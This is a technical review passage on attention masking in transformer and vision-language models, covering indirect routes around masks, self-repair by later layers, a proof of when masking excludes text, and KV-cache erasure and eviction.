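In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used masks to repair errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another vision-language model. They asked it about one image while the prompt also contained five irrelevant ones. They then blocked attention to the irrelevant images in nine of the model's 28 layers, all in the middle. The repair rates below are for 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without the extra images and incorrectly with them. The damage rates are for 4,118 questions that it answered correctly both ways.

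| Tokens that could not read the irrelevant images | Errors repaired | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 3% | 2% |
| All text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| All tokens | 56% | 5% |

The answer position attended mostly to text, with at most 13% of its attention on images in any layer, and the question tokens already contained information from the irrelevant images. A mask that blocked attention from image tokens to earlier tokens, including those of other images, corrected only 10% of the errors and damaged 57% of the correct answers. Information from the irrelevant images could still reach the answer through the question tokens, and the mask disrupted connections the model needed.

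### When the direct edge does matter

Masking attention from the answer position alone can have a measurable effect. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 pairs of an image and a yes/no question. They blocked the answer position from reading one part of the prompt at a time, in all 36 layers, and repeated the experiment with the question placed before and after the image.

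| Part the answer position could not read | Accuracy, question after image | Accuracy, question before image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.576 |
| Question | 0.532 | 0.580 |
| Image | 0.588 | 0.480 |
| Random text of the same length | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When the question came after the image, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no sit between the question and the answer position. These tokens could still attend to the question and pass its information on. The knockout therefore measures only what direct attention to the question adds to this indirect route, which is less than the model's full dependence on the question.

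However, random guessing would score about 0.5 on these questions. The model beat that by only 0.088 before masking, and the mask removed 0.056 of that margin, nearly two thirds. The drop was small partly because the questions were hard, so it is weak evidence that most of the question's content got around the mask. Gandikota and colleagues' task is much better suited to that comparison because the model started from 100%.

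When the question came before the image, blocking the question had no effect, while blocking the image caused a drop of 0.096. The researchers conclude that the answer position draws on the image rather than the question in this order. But image tokens that follow a question can attend to it, so they may pass its content to the answer position. When the researchers paired one image with two different questions, the image tokens' vectors were identical across the two questions if the image came first. If the question came first, their similarity fell to 0.825 by the final layer. Blocking the image may therefore have removed some of the question's content too.

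A wider "downstream" knockout, which blocked all the tokens after the question as well as the answer position, more than doubled the drop in accuracy from losing the image, to 0.204. That would put accuracy at about 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the wider knockout must have disrupted the model's processing in addition to removing information. The researchers treat it only as supporting evidence. Widening a mask closes routes through other tokens, but it makes the drop in accuracy harder to interpret.

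### Three sources of a surviving answer

Suppose the prompt is "Apple bought Beats Music in 2014. The iPhone maker paid a high price. Beats Music is owned by", and the model still answers "Apple" when the answer position can't read that word. There are three possible sources:

- **Relay tokens.** "Bought", "maker" or other later tokens may have read "Apple" and passed it on.
- **Other text.** The words "iPhone maker" imply the same company.
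- **The model's parameters.** The model may have learned in training who owns Beats Music.

Geva and colleagues studied the last of these, using prompts that never contain the answer, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that early MLPs add facts about the subject to the residual stream at its last token. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words most strongly associated with this vector were related to the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP updates reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Attention heads at the final position then extracted the relevant fact, and some stored the link between subject and answer in their own matrices. Masking a sentence that states a fact leaves this stored knowledge in place, although masking the subject's name can make it much harder to retrieve.

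A sequence of control runs can separate the three sources. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Run | What can still supply "Apple" | Probability of "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| A. The answer position cannot read "Apple" | Relays, other text, parameters | 0.90 |
| B. Same mask, but the prompt has "Google" instead of "Apple" | Other text, parameters | 0.55 |
| C. No later token can read "Apple" in any layer | Other text, parameters | 0.85 |
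| D. As C, with "The buyer" instead of "The iPhone maker" | Parameters | 0.80 |
| E. As D, with a made-up company instead of "Beats Music" | Nothing but guessing | 0.02 |

The fall from A to B can only come from relays, because the answer position can't attend to the word that changed. Run B is lower than run C because the relays now carry "Google", which competes with "Apple". The fall from C to D comes from the other text, and the fall from D to E comes from knowledge about Beats Music.

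The other text adds only 0.05 here because the model already knows the answer, so these differences don't measure how much each source contributes. If the company had been made up from the start, "iPhone maker" might have made a much larger difference. When either of two sources is sufficient, removing one has little effect because the other remains. The same happens within one head when two tokens have the same content.

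Lasri and colleagues considered whether BERT could choose the verb form without the noun, since a determiner such as "this" or "these" also shows whether the noun is singular or plural. Accuracy dropped sharply when no token could attend to the noun, which suggests that such clues were not enough to replace it.

An effect that survives masking may also have nothing to do with the masked text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) studied filler tokens, such as the digits of pi or the numbers from 1 upwards, inserted between a question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, yet it can improve a model's answers. They used 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers to test whether Qwen3-235B uses the filler to process the earlier text.

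With ten worked examples in the prompt, adding the digits of pi as filler raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.329. The gain was the same when a mask blocked the filler from attending to the examples. Accuracy did not improve, at 70.3% without filler, 69.8% with it and 69.1% with filler and the mask. Information from the examples could still reach the filler through the final question, because the mask let the filler attend to the question's tokens, which had attended to the examples.

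Another test closed that route by preventing the filler from reading anything before it. Without worked examples, filler that counted upwards raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without this mask and to 60.7% with it. The masked filler produces essentially the same vectors for every question, so it can't be working on the multiplication or relaying parts of it. Separate runs gave similar results, with accuracy rising from a lower baseline of 41.8% to 47.2% with unmasked filler and 48.8% with masked filler.

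Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may help by changing how attention is distributed or by shifting positions. Extra tokens enter the softmax at every position that can attend to them, so they change the weights on all other tokens even if they carry no relevant information. Irrelevant images also have an effect of this kind. Huynh and colleagues found that five solid black images lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across three models, compared with 13.3 for five real images.

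### Timing and bottlenecks

Masking only one layer usually does little, since the same information can cross in another layer. Lasri and colleagues found almost no effect from masking a single layer in BERT. Geva and colleagues blocked windows of several layers for this reason, but acknowledge that information may still have crossed before the window began. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses windows and all-layer knockouts for the same reason.

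The right window of layers to block depends on which information the experimenter wants to cut. In Geva and colleagues' prompts, information from the words that name the relation, such as "is owned by", reached the final position in earlier layers than information from the subject. At its strongest, blocking attention to those words lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. A window chosen to block the subject information would have started after much of the relation information had already arrived.

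Masking attention has little effect in layers after the final position has received the information required for the output. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this by changing the vectors of all earlier tokens from a chosen layer onwards. On questions about capital cities, three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters kept their normal accuracy when random vectors replaced those of the earlier tokens in the top 30% of layers. The models also worked without further processing of the earlier tokens in the top half of layers.

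In a more specific test, the researchers asked "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in the top third of the layers. By then, the information about Italy was already in other residual streams, including that of the answer position.

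There were exceptions. On single-digit arithmetic, a model trained for mathematics tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention entirely reduced its performance to chance, whichever layer the skipping started from. On SQuAD, a test in which models find answers in a paragraph, Mistral-7B needed its earlier tokens intact almost to the last layer. The depth after which masking is pointless therefore varies, and has to be measured for each model and task.

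Some computations have to pass through a few connections, so even a narrow mask there can do serious damage. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took models trained on whole words and word fragments and fed them text one character at a time. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B lost only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. The researchers found that the models rebuild the original words internally, and could recover between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the vectors at the characters, depending on the model and dataset.

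The researchers then blocked the characters of each word from attending to one another, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell sharply when the mask began in the early layers and much less when it began later. Masking only the first five layers also reduced the share of words they could recover.

A single letter carries little meaning, so the useful information doesn't exist until some position combines the letters. Tokens outside the word could still attend to its letters one by one and combine them, but this didn't make up for the loss. The mask's formula also blocks each character from attending to itself, which may have caused part of the damage.

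The effect of removing words also depended on the layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing those words from the characters' vectors did great damage. The later layers recovered most of the words, but removing them after that point had little effect because the rest of the network had already used their information.

A mask has the most effect when it begins before other positions have attended to the source and covers the tokens that would relay its information. It doesn't always need to cover every layer. Huynh and colleagues repaired 47% of errors by blocking the text tokens in nine middle layers, and 57% by blocking them in all 28. Blocking them only in the earlier layers repaired 8% to 33% of errors, depending on the benchmark, and blocking them only in the later layers repaired 5% to 13%. Guaranteeing that the source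 has no remaining influence is a stricter requirement than reducing errors.

Swapping the source's vectors layer by layer, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did with "Italy" and "France", is a good way to choose the layer where a mask should begin. If a swap at some layer no longer changes the answer, a mask that starts there is too late to keep the source's content out.

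## Do later layers compensate when attention is disrupted?

In self-repair, later components change their outputs after an ablation, which makes up for part of the loss. This differs from the cases in the previous section, where answers often survived a mask because other tokens had already read the masked text, so nothing else in the network had to change. Researchers have found self-repair in many language models, but mostly by ablating the outputs of heads, layers or neurons rather than by changing attention weights.

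### Telling self-repair from redundancy

Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of "Oslo", and either contribution is enough to keep it the top answer. If an experimenter removes one head and the other still adds 3, the logit falls by 3. This is redundancy. In self-repair, the second head adds nothing until the first is removed, then adds 3, so the logit doesn't fall. "Oslo" remains the top answer in both cases, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

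*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which redundancy looks like self-repair. Several components carry the same information, so ablating any one of them does not flip the decision, even though the networks contain no repair mechanism. Each component therefore looks dispensable under ablation, but replacing one component's content with content from another input does flip the decision.

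Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing the actual change in the correct token's logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it removes this contribution, so the change in direct effect is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table lists other possible outcomes for the same head.

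| Change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components made the loss worse |
| −0.5 | 0 | No compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcompensation |

By this measure, self-repair in the two-head example is 0 in the redundant case and 3 in the other.

### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang, Variengien and colleagues first described this compensation in 2022, in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy this name to the final position. After the researchers ablated those heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying.

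Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three main name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they ablated the name movers again with the backups frozen at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

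That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained in direct effect. Other components may have compensated for the frozen backups in turn, so a rise in direct effect can overstate how much of the answer depends on that rise.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole attention layers by substituting outputs from other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the predicted token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

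Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For the smaller models, they used a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of training text. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text, and then they recorded the logit of the correct next token.

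A typical head has a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. This keeps tokens on which the head does almost nothing from dominating the average, but the results may not apply to the other 98% of tokens.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Some heads in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relation to the change in the logit. On some tokens, the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

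### Rescaling by layer normalisation

An ablation that shortens the residual stream also lowers the scale by which normalisation divides it, from $S$ to $S'$, so everything that remains counts for more. For a head whose output reaches only the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50.

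Rescaling restores much less of the gap between two close candidates, because it enlarges both of their logits. If a rival token had a logit of 14 and the head didn't affect it, the correct token's lead was 1 before the ablation. That lead would fall to 0.50 without rescaling and falls to 0.51 with it. The correct token's own logit therefore appears substantially repaired, even though the model's preference for it over the rival is almost as weak as it would be without rescaling.

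When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with an output from other text, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens. It fell on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across models, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the figure for each token to between 0 and 100%. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they warn against treating it as precise.

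Other studies attribute less of the compensation to normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Both studies concern choices between specific answers, where rescaling should matter less. Ahmad and colleagues also swapped a signal for its opposite instead of removing it, and a swap does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

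### Suppression that eases off

Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones add. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and an MLP neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If an experimenter ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The measured self-repair is 0.7, although no component has taken over the head's task. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

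A small number of neurons can account for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most responsive neuron varied between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive for more than 16% of the selected tokens.

McDougall and colleagues found an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting. When other heads support that token less, this head suppresses it less.

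McGrath and colleagues found that the split in self-repair between reduced suppression and backup heads depended on the depth of the ablated layer, so there is no general figure for it. Later attention layers supplied more of the response when the ablation was early. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs that reduced their suppression.

### Why a model would contain backups

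A model never loses a head in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would prepare it for that. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it writes a signal to the residual stream that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start doing so on the original task when they are given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read.

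Later layers may not compensate for every disrupted head. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that this self-repair doesn't occur for heads that attend to the previous token, or for induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

The response also appears to depend on which information is missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads, chosen to harm task performance about as much as ablating the name movers, but this did not reveal the known backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model that is only partly a transformer, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

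### Is the response already active before the ablation?

Later components might respond in the same graded way with or without an intervention. This is a simpler possibility than "repair", which suggests that a component detects damage and switches on. To test it, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

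The researchers paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value, then moved these core neurons between their values on the two versions. At a dose of $\lambda=1$ a neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it takes the midpoint, and at −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement. For each later component, they measured its contribution $E$ to the verdict and fitted

$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda$$

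A component with a negative $\gamma$ supports the original verdict more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The measured contributions were close to straight lines. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. If a component with a negative $\gamma$ switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise.

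Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already active. This fits suppression well but is less convincing for backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name-moving circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. But a head can have a negative slope without having opposed the right answer beforehand. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backups already supported the right answer by 0.57, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers ablated more name movers. A graded response that exists all along accounts for both results, whether or not it begins as opposition.

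Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in runs without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer opposed it less and sometimes reinforced it. The opposition came mainly from MLPs.

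GPT-2 has backup name movers but didn't show this pattern, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair. Such opposition may explain why the effect of ablating neighbouring layers together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed the second pass of selected layers. For layers 7 to 9, the separate increases in prediction loss added up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three second passes together raised the loss by only 8.07. For layers 7, 11 and 15, which aren't adjacent, the separate increases added up to 16.32 and the joint increase was 16.49.

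Removing a component together with its backup would cause a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, because the backup could no longer compensate. Removing neighbouring layers together instead causes a smaller loss than the sum. This would be expected if each layer partly corrects the one before, since removing both also removes a correction that is no longer needed. *Accordion* cautions that non-additive effects are not enough to identify a mechanism.

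### From head outputs to attention weights

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a small transformer with ten attention layers and no MLPs to continue arithmetic sequences. They then replaced some numbers in each sequence with 0 and tested whether the model could still predict the correct next number. They also made the attention weights uniform in four, six or all eight heads of one layer at a time, so that these heads averaged over all earlier positions regardless of content.

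| Numbers replaced with 0 | No heads changed | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten layers in which the researchers could make the change. It fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. If any one layer's attention pattern had been indispensable, accuracy would have collapsed when that layer was changed, and the average in the first row would have dropped to about 85%. Averaging could still hide a smaller dependence on one layer. With 30% of the numbers replaced, the 2-point fall in the last column could come from a 20-point fall when one layer was changed and no fall for the others.

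This is evidence that a model can tolerate the loss of one layer's attention pattern, but not that later layers compensated for it. The other nine layers may already have carried enough information. Garg and Beck measured accuracy but didn't compare the direct contributions of later heads before and after the change. Their model also had no MLPs, which are one of the main sources of compensation in larger models.

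*Deneb-Vritra* leaves the same question open for masking. The model could choose an option by following a name instead of a description. Preventing a marker token from reading the name at a single layer reduced this shortcut by up to 41.2 percentage points, but masking four layers together reduced it more. The study attributes this to redundant reading across layers. Later layers might also have drawn more on the name because the mask stopped an earlier layer from reading it. Only comparing the later layers' outputs with and without the mask could show whether they did.

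Some of the evidence from ablations also applies to masking. Later layers receive only the residual stream, so if masking a token changes a head's output by a certain vector, an unmasked later layer responds exactly as it would if an ablation had caused the same change. But masking usually causes a different change, because an ablation replaces everything the head had copied, while a mask on one token leaves the head attending to the others.

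Masks can also disable some of the backups. In the sentence about Mary and John, if an experimenter stops only the three name movers from reading "Mary", the backup heads can still read the name and copy it. If the mask covers every head at the final position, the backups can't read "Mary" from that position either, although relay tokens may still supply the name. Normalisation and suppression by MLPs don't depend on reading the name again, so they could still offset part of the loss. Backup heads would therefore probably help less under a wide mask than the ablation studies suggest, but those studies didn't test this.

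Measuring self-repair under a mask requires recomputing the head's direct effect from its new output. If that effect drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the logit falls by only 0.08, later components have offset 0.12 of the 0.2 drop. Treating the full 0.5 as lost would give 0.42, which wrongly attributes to later layers the 0.3 that the head still contributes, including anything it gained when softmax redistributed its attention.

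The measure fails if the mask applies only at earlier positions, because heads there have no direct effect on the next token. Gong and colleagues' freezing test suits these cases better. An experimenter could apply the mask, hold one later component at its original output, and see whether the answer gets worse. If it does, that component was compensating for the mask.

Compensation may also weaken interventions that increase attention to a text. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer counteracted a layer's output more strongly as they scaled that output up, at least until they had doubled it. They suggest this may be one reason activation steering often needs very large changes. Boosting attention could be counteracted in a similar way if it enlarged the parts of a layer's output that the next layer normally cancels. Their experiments scaled whole layers, so it is unknown whether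 this happens when an experimenter raises the weights on one instruction.

### Does compensation also make effects unpredictable?

If later layers always offset 70% of a change, the final effect would be smaller but easy to predict, so a direct effect of 1 would become 0.3. The final effect is harder to predict when the percentage varies. If it ranges from 50% to 90%, the final effect ranges from 0.5 down to 0.1, a fivefold difference. If it exceeds 100%, the effect changes sign, and the intervention no longer controls even the direction of the change.

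Control depends on the effect that remains after later layers compensate, which can be harder to predict than the compensation itself. McGrath and colleagues found that a linear fit on the direct effects at layer 23 explained 92% of the variance in compensation. If the slope of that fit corresponded to 70% compensation, the remaining effect would be much smaller than the direct effect, but the unexplained variation would be just as large. The direct effect would then explain only about 68% of the variance in the final result. Layer 23 also had the best fit of any layer, and the study covered only whole layers and factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda found far less regularity for single heads on ordinary text.

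Ahmad and colleagues argue that some of this irregularity comes from the ablations themselves, because setting a neuron to zero can deliver very different doses on different pairs of statements. On their scale, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its original value, 0 moves it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 moves it to its value on the opposite statement. If a neuron has a value of 3 on one statement and −1 on its opposite, changing the 3 to zero is a dose of −0.5. If the values are 1.5 and 0.5, changing the 1.5 to zero is a dose of −2, well past the opposite value.

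Attention weights are easier to control in this respect, because one head's output changes in proportion to the change in a single weight. If later layers also responded linearly, an experimenter could measure the effect of a small change on a given prompt and scale it up. Ahmad and colleagues' lines suggest this might work over a limited range, but they describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs on one task, and the response levelled off beyond a full reversal of the signal.

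It is also hard to predict which components will compensate. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their importance grew after an ablation, then measured which heads compensated on new prompts. The ranking was very good at finding the known backup name movers, but across twelve tests involving four kinds of head, its average agreement with the measured compensation was only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

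## When does masking guarantee that text has no influence?

If a mask stops every position outside a span of text from attending to that span, in every head and layer and from the start, then a pure transformer's output cannot depend on the span's content. Researchers can prove this without assuming anything about how the model was trained, whereas they have to measure the effects of most other masks. Self-repair doesn't weaken the guarantee, because later layers can't restore information that never reached them.

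### The proof

Let $X$ be the span, and suppose a mask prevents every position outside $X$ from attending to any position in $X$. Positions in $X$ may still attend to anything before them, since no position outside $X$ attends to them. Then replacing the text in $X$ with any other text of the same length leaves the vector $x_i^{\ell}$ unchanged for every position $i$ outside $X$ and every layer $\ell$. The proof is by induction on the layers.

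1. Before the first layer, $x_i^0$ depends only on the token at $i$ and its position number, and the replacement changes neither.
2. Suppose all the outside vectors are unchanged after layer $\ell-1$. In layer $\ell$, a head at $i$ computes its query from $x_i^{\ell-1}$, and the keys and values it can read come from other outside positions. The masked scores add $e^{-\infty}=0$ to the softmax's denominator, so they don't affect the remaining weights. The head's output is therefore unchanged.
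3. The MLP and the normalisation steps work on position $i$ alone, so $x_i^{\ell}$ is unchanged too.

The logits come from the last outside vector, so every next-token probability is the same for both texts, which meets the first section's definition of exclusion. The same holds for longer outputs as long as the mask also stops each new token from attending to the span. The first new token has the same probabilities whatever the span contains. Given that token, so does the second, and so on.

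*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) uses this argument to make marked text provably invisible to a model. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) gives a more general version. Let $A_\ell(i)$ be the positions that $i$ may read in layer $\ell$, and let $R_\ell(i)$ be the set of input tokens on which its vector can depend after that layer. Then

$$R_0(i)=\{i\},\qquad R_\ell(i)=R_{\ell-1}(i)\,\cup\bigcup_{j\in A_\ell(i)}R_{\ell-1}(j)$$

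An experimenter can work out these sets from the masks without running the model. A token missing from the answer position's final set cannot affect the answer, whatever the trained weights are. A token in the set may still have no effect, because the trained weights may leave the permitted routes unused.

*Post-Boundary Bridge* applies the rule to a mask that divides a text into blocks and lets each position attend only within its own block. Suppose a label is drawn at random from $K$ candidates and appears only just before a boundary. A model that answers from the other side of the boundary can name the label with probability at most $1/K$, however many layers it has.

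### Details that can break the proof

Zeroing attention weights after the softmax doesn't exclude a text unless the experimenter also rescales the remaining weights. Without rescaling, the text's scores still affect those weights through the softmax denominator. Suppose two tokens outside the text each have a softmax numerator $e^{s}$ of 1. If the text is a word with a numerator of 2, the outside tokens get weights of 0.25 each. If it is a different word with a numerator of 6, they get 0.125 each. The head's output is half as large in the second case, so it still depends on which word the experimenter tried to remove. Lasri and colleagues zeroed weights without rescaling, so even their widest intervention, which removed every token's attention to the noun in BERT, did not fully exclude the noun.

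The third step of the proof assumes that an MLP treats each position separately. Mixture-of-experts models replace the MLP with many smaller ones and send each token to a few of them. If tokens compete for limited room in these experts, a masked token could change how the model processes an unmasked one. *What the Model Cannot See* lists a separate per-token check for one such model, Qwen3-Coder-80B. The proof is about the mathematical model, so an error in a mask's implementation can still let the masked text influence the output. The paper also verifies the guarantee for each model on the software that runs it.

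The masked span's length can also leak. Suppose a masked medical result is either "negative", at one token, or "positive for influenza A", at five. Later tokens can't attend to either phrase, but their position numbers are four higher in the second case. The guarantee therefore applies only when comparing texts of equal length in the same place. Padding all possible results to the same number of tokens would prevent this leak.

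An experimenter could also number the later positions as if the span weren't there. Tokens outside the span would then have the same embeddings and position numbers, and could attend to the same tokens, as in a prompt without the span, so masking would produce the same output as deletion. If some layers can attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens, the experimenter would also have to adjust those windows so that the span doesn't count toward the limit.

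### One layer or one reader left open

Suppose a model with 32 layers is given the prompt "Ana moved to Oslo. She likes the city. Ana lives in", and a mask stops every later position from attending to "Oslo" in layers 2 to 32 but not in layer 1. Then "city" can still act as a relay token by attending to "Oslo" in layer 1 and passing the information to the final "in" in any later layer.

The number of paths that remain depends heavily on which layer is left open. In the path count from the section on indirect routes, with a distance of ten tokens, 273 million of the 1.1 billion paths (24%) remain if only layer 1 is open. If only layer 32 is open, only the direct path remains, because a relay token would have no later layer in which to pass anything on. That path is still enough to break the guarantee, since the answer position can read "Oslo" in layer 32 and use it at once.

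Text can also keep its influence if the mask leaves one later token able to attend to it. Suppose the mask blocks attention to "Oslo" from every later token except the full stop after it. The full stop can attend to "Oslo" in all 32 layers, and every token after the full stop can attend to the full stop. A full stop means little by itself, but its residual stream can hold whatever the attention heads there copy into it.

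*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) estimates how much one speaker influences another by comparing a language model's predictions of a message with and without a mask. The mask stops the new message from attending to the other speaker's recent messages but, by design, lets all the text in between attend to them. In a two-person conversation, that text includes earlier replies by the speaker of the new message. The new message can attend to those replies, so the masked messages can still influence the predictions indirectly.

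The researchers acknowledge this indirect leakage and expect it to be small, but they haven't measured it. Their estimate therefore measures only what direct reading adds to the model's predictions, and it could be close to zero even if the other speaker had shaped the whole conversation.

### Masks that start too late

As noted in the first section, a mask applied after the model has processed the prompt doesn't change the entries already in the KV cache. If the mask hides "Oslo", new tokens can still attend to the cached entries for "city", which may already contain information from "Oslo". Removing the entries for "Oslo" from the cache has the same limitation.

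Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, tested how much this matters in practice. They gave Qwen3-8B long texts, each with two statements that assigned different random numbers to the same random key. After the model processed each text, they erased the earlier statement and asked for the key's number. The right answer was the later number, and the model couldn't have learned either number in training.

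Li and colleagues report that removing the earlier statement's cache entries and shifting the rest to close the gap can fail completely. Recomputing 15% of the later text didn't reliably fix this, whether they chose the part right after the erased statement or the part nearest the question. Failed attempts often produced longer answers with extra numbers, which suggests that the erased number still influenced the output. But the test counted only exact answers as correct, so some failures may reflect damage to the cache instead.

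Their own method trains a small add-on network to write substitute keys and values into the erased positions and leaves the rest of the cache unchanged. The substitutes have to counteract the information from the erased text that later tokens already carry. On texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the method gave nearly perfect answers, as good as recomputing everything after the erased statement. On long documents with a misleading passage, it did better than the other shortcuts but worse than full recomputation.

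The method doesn't guarantee that the erased text has no influence, even where its answers are perfect, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it does. The later tokens' cache entries still reflect the erased text, and the substitute entries are computed from it. A differently worded question might lead the model to reveal some of it.

### Cache eviction

Many systems delete part of the KV cache to save memory, a practice known as eviction. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) writes it as a mask that changes over time. If $r_{t,i}$ is 1 while token $i$ is in the cache at step $t$ and 0 afterwards, the attention weights become

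$$a_{t,i}=\frac{r_{t,i}\,e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j r_{t,j}\,e^{s_{t,j}}},\qquad r_{t+1,i}\le r_{t,i}$$

The inequality means that an evicted token can't return. Because $r_{t,i}$ starts at 1, later tokens have usually attended to the token before its eviction, so eviction doesn't guarantee that its content is gone. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep following an evicted instruction.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The 541 prompts came from a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as which language to answer in. The model processed the instructions in full, then the method evicted a fixed share of their cache entries before the model answered.

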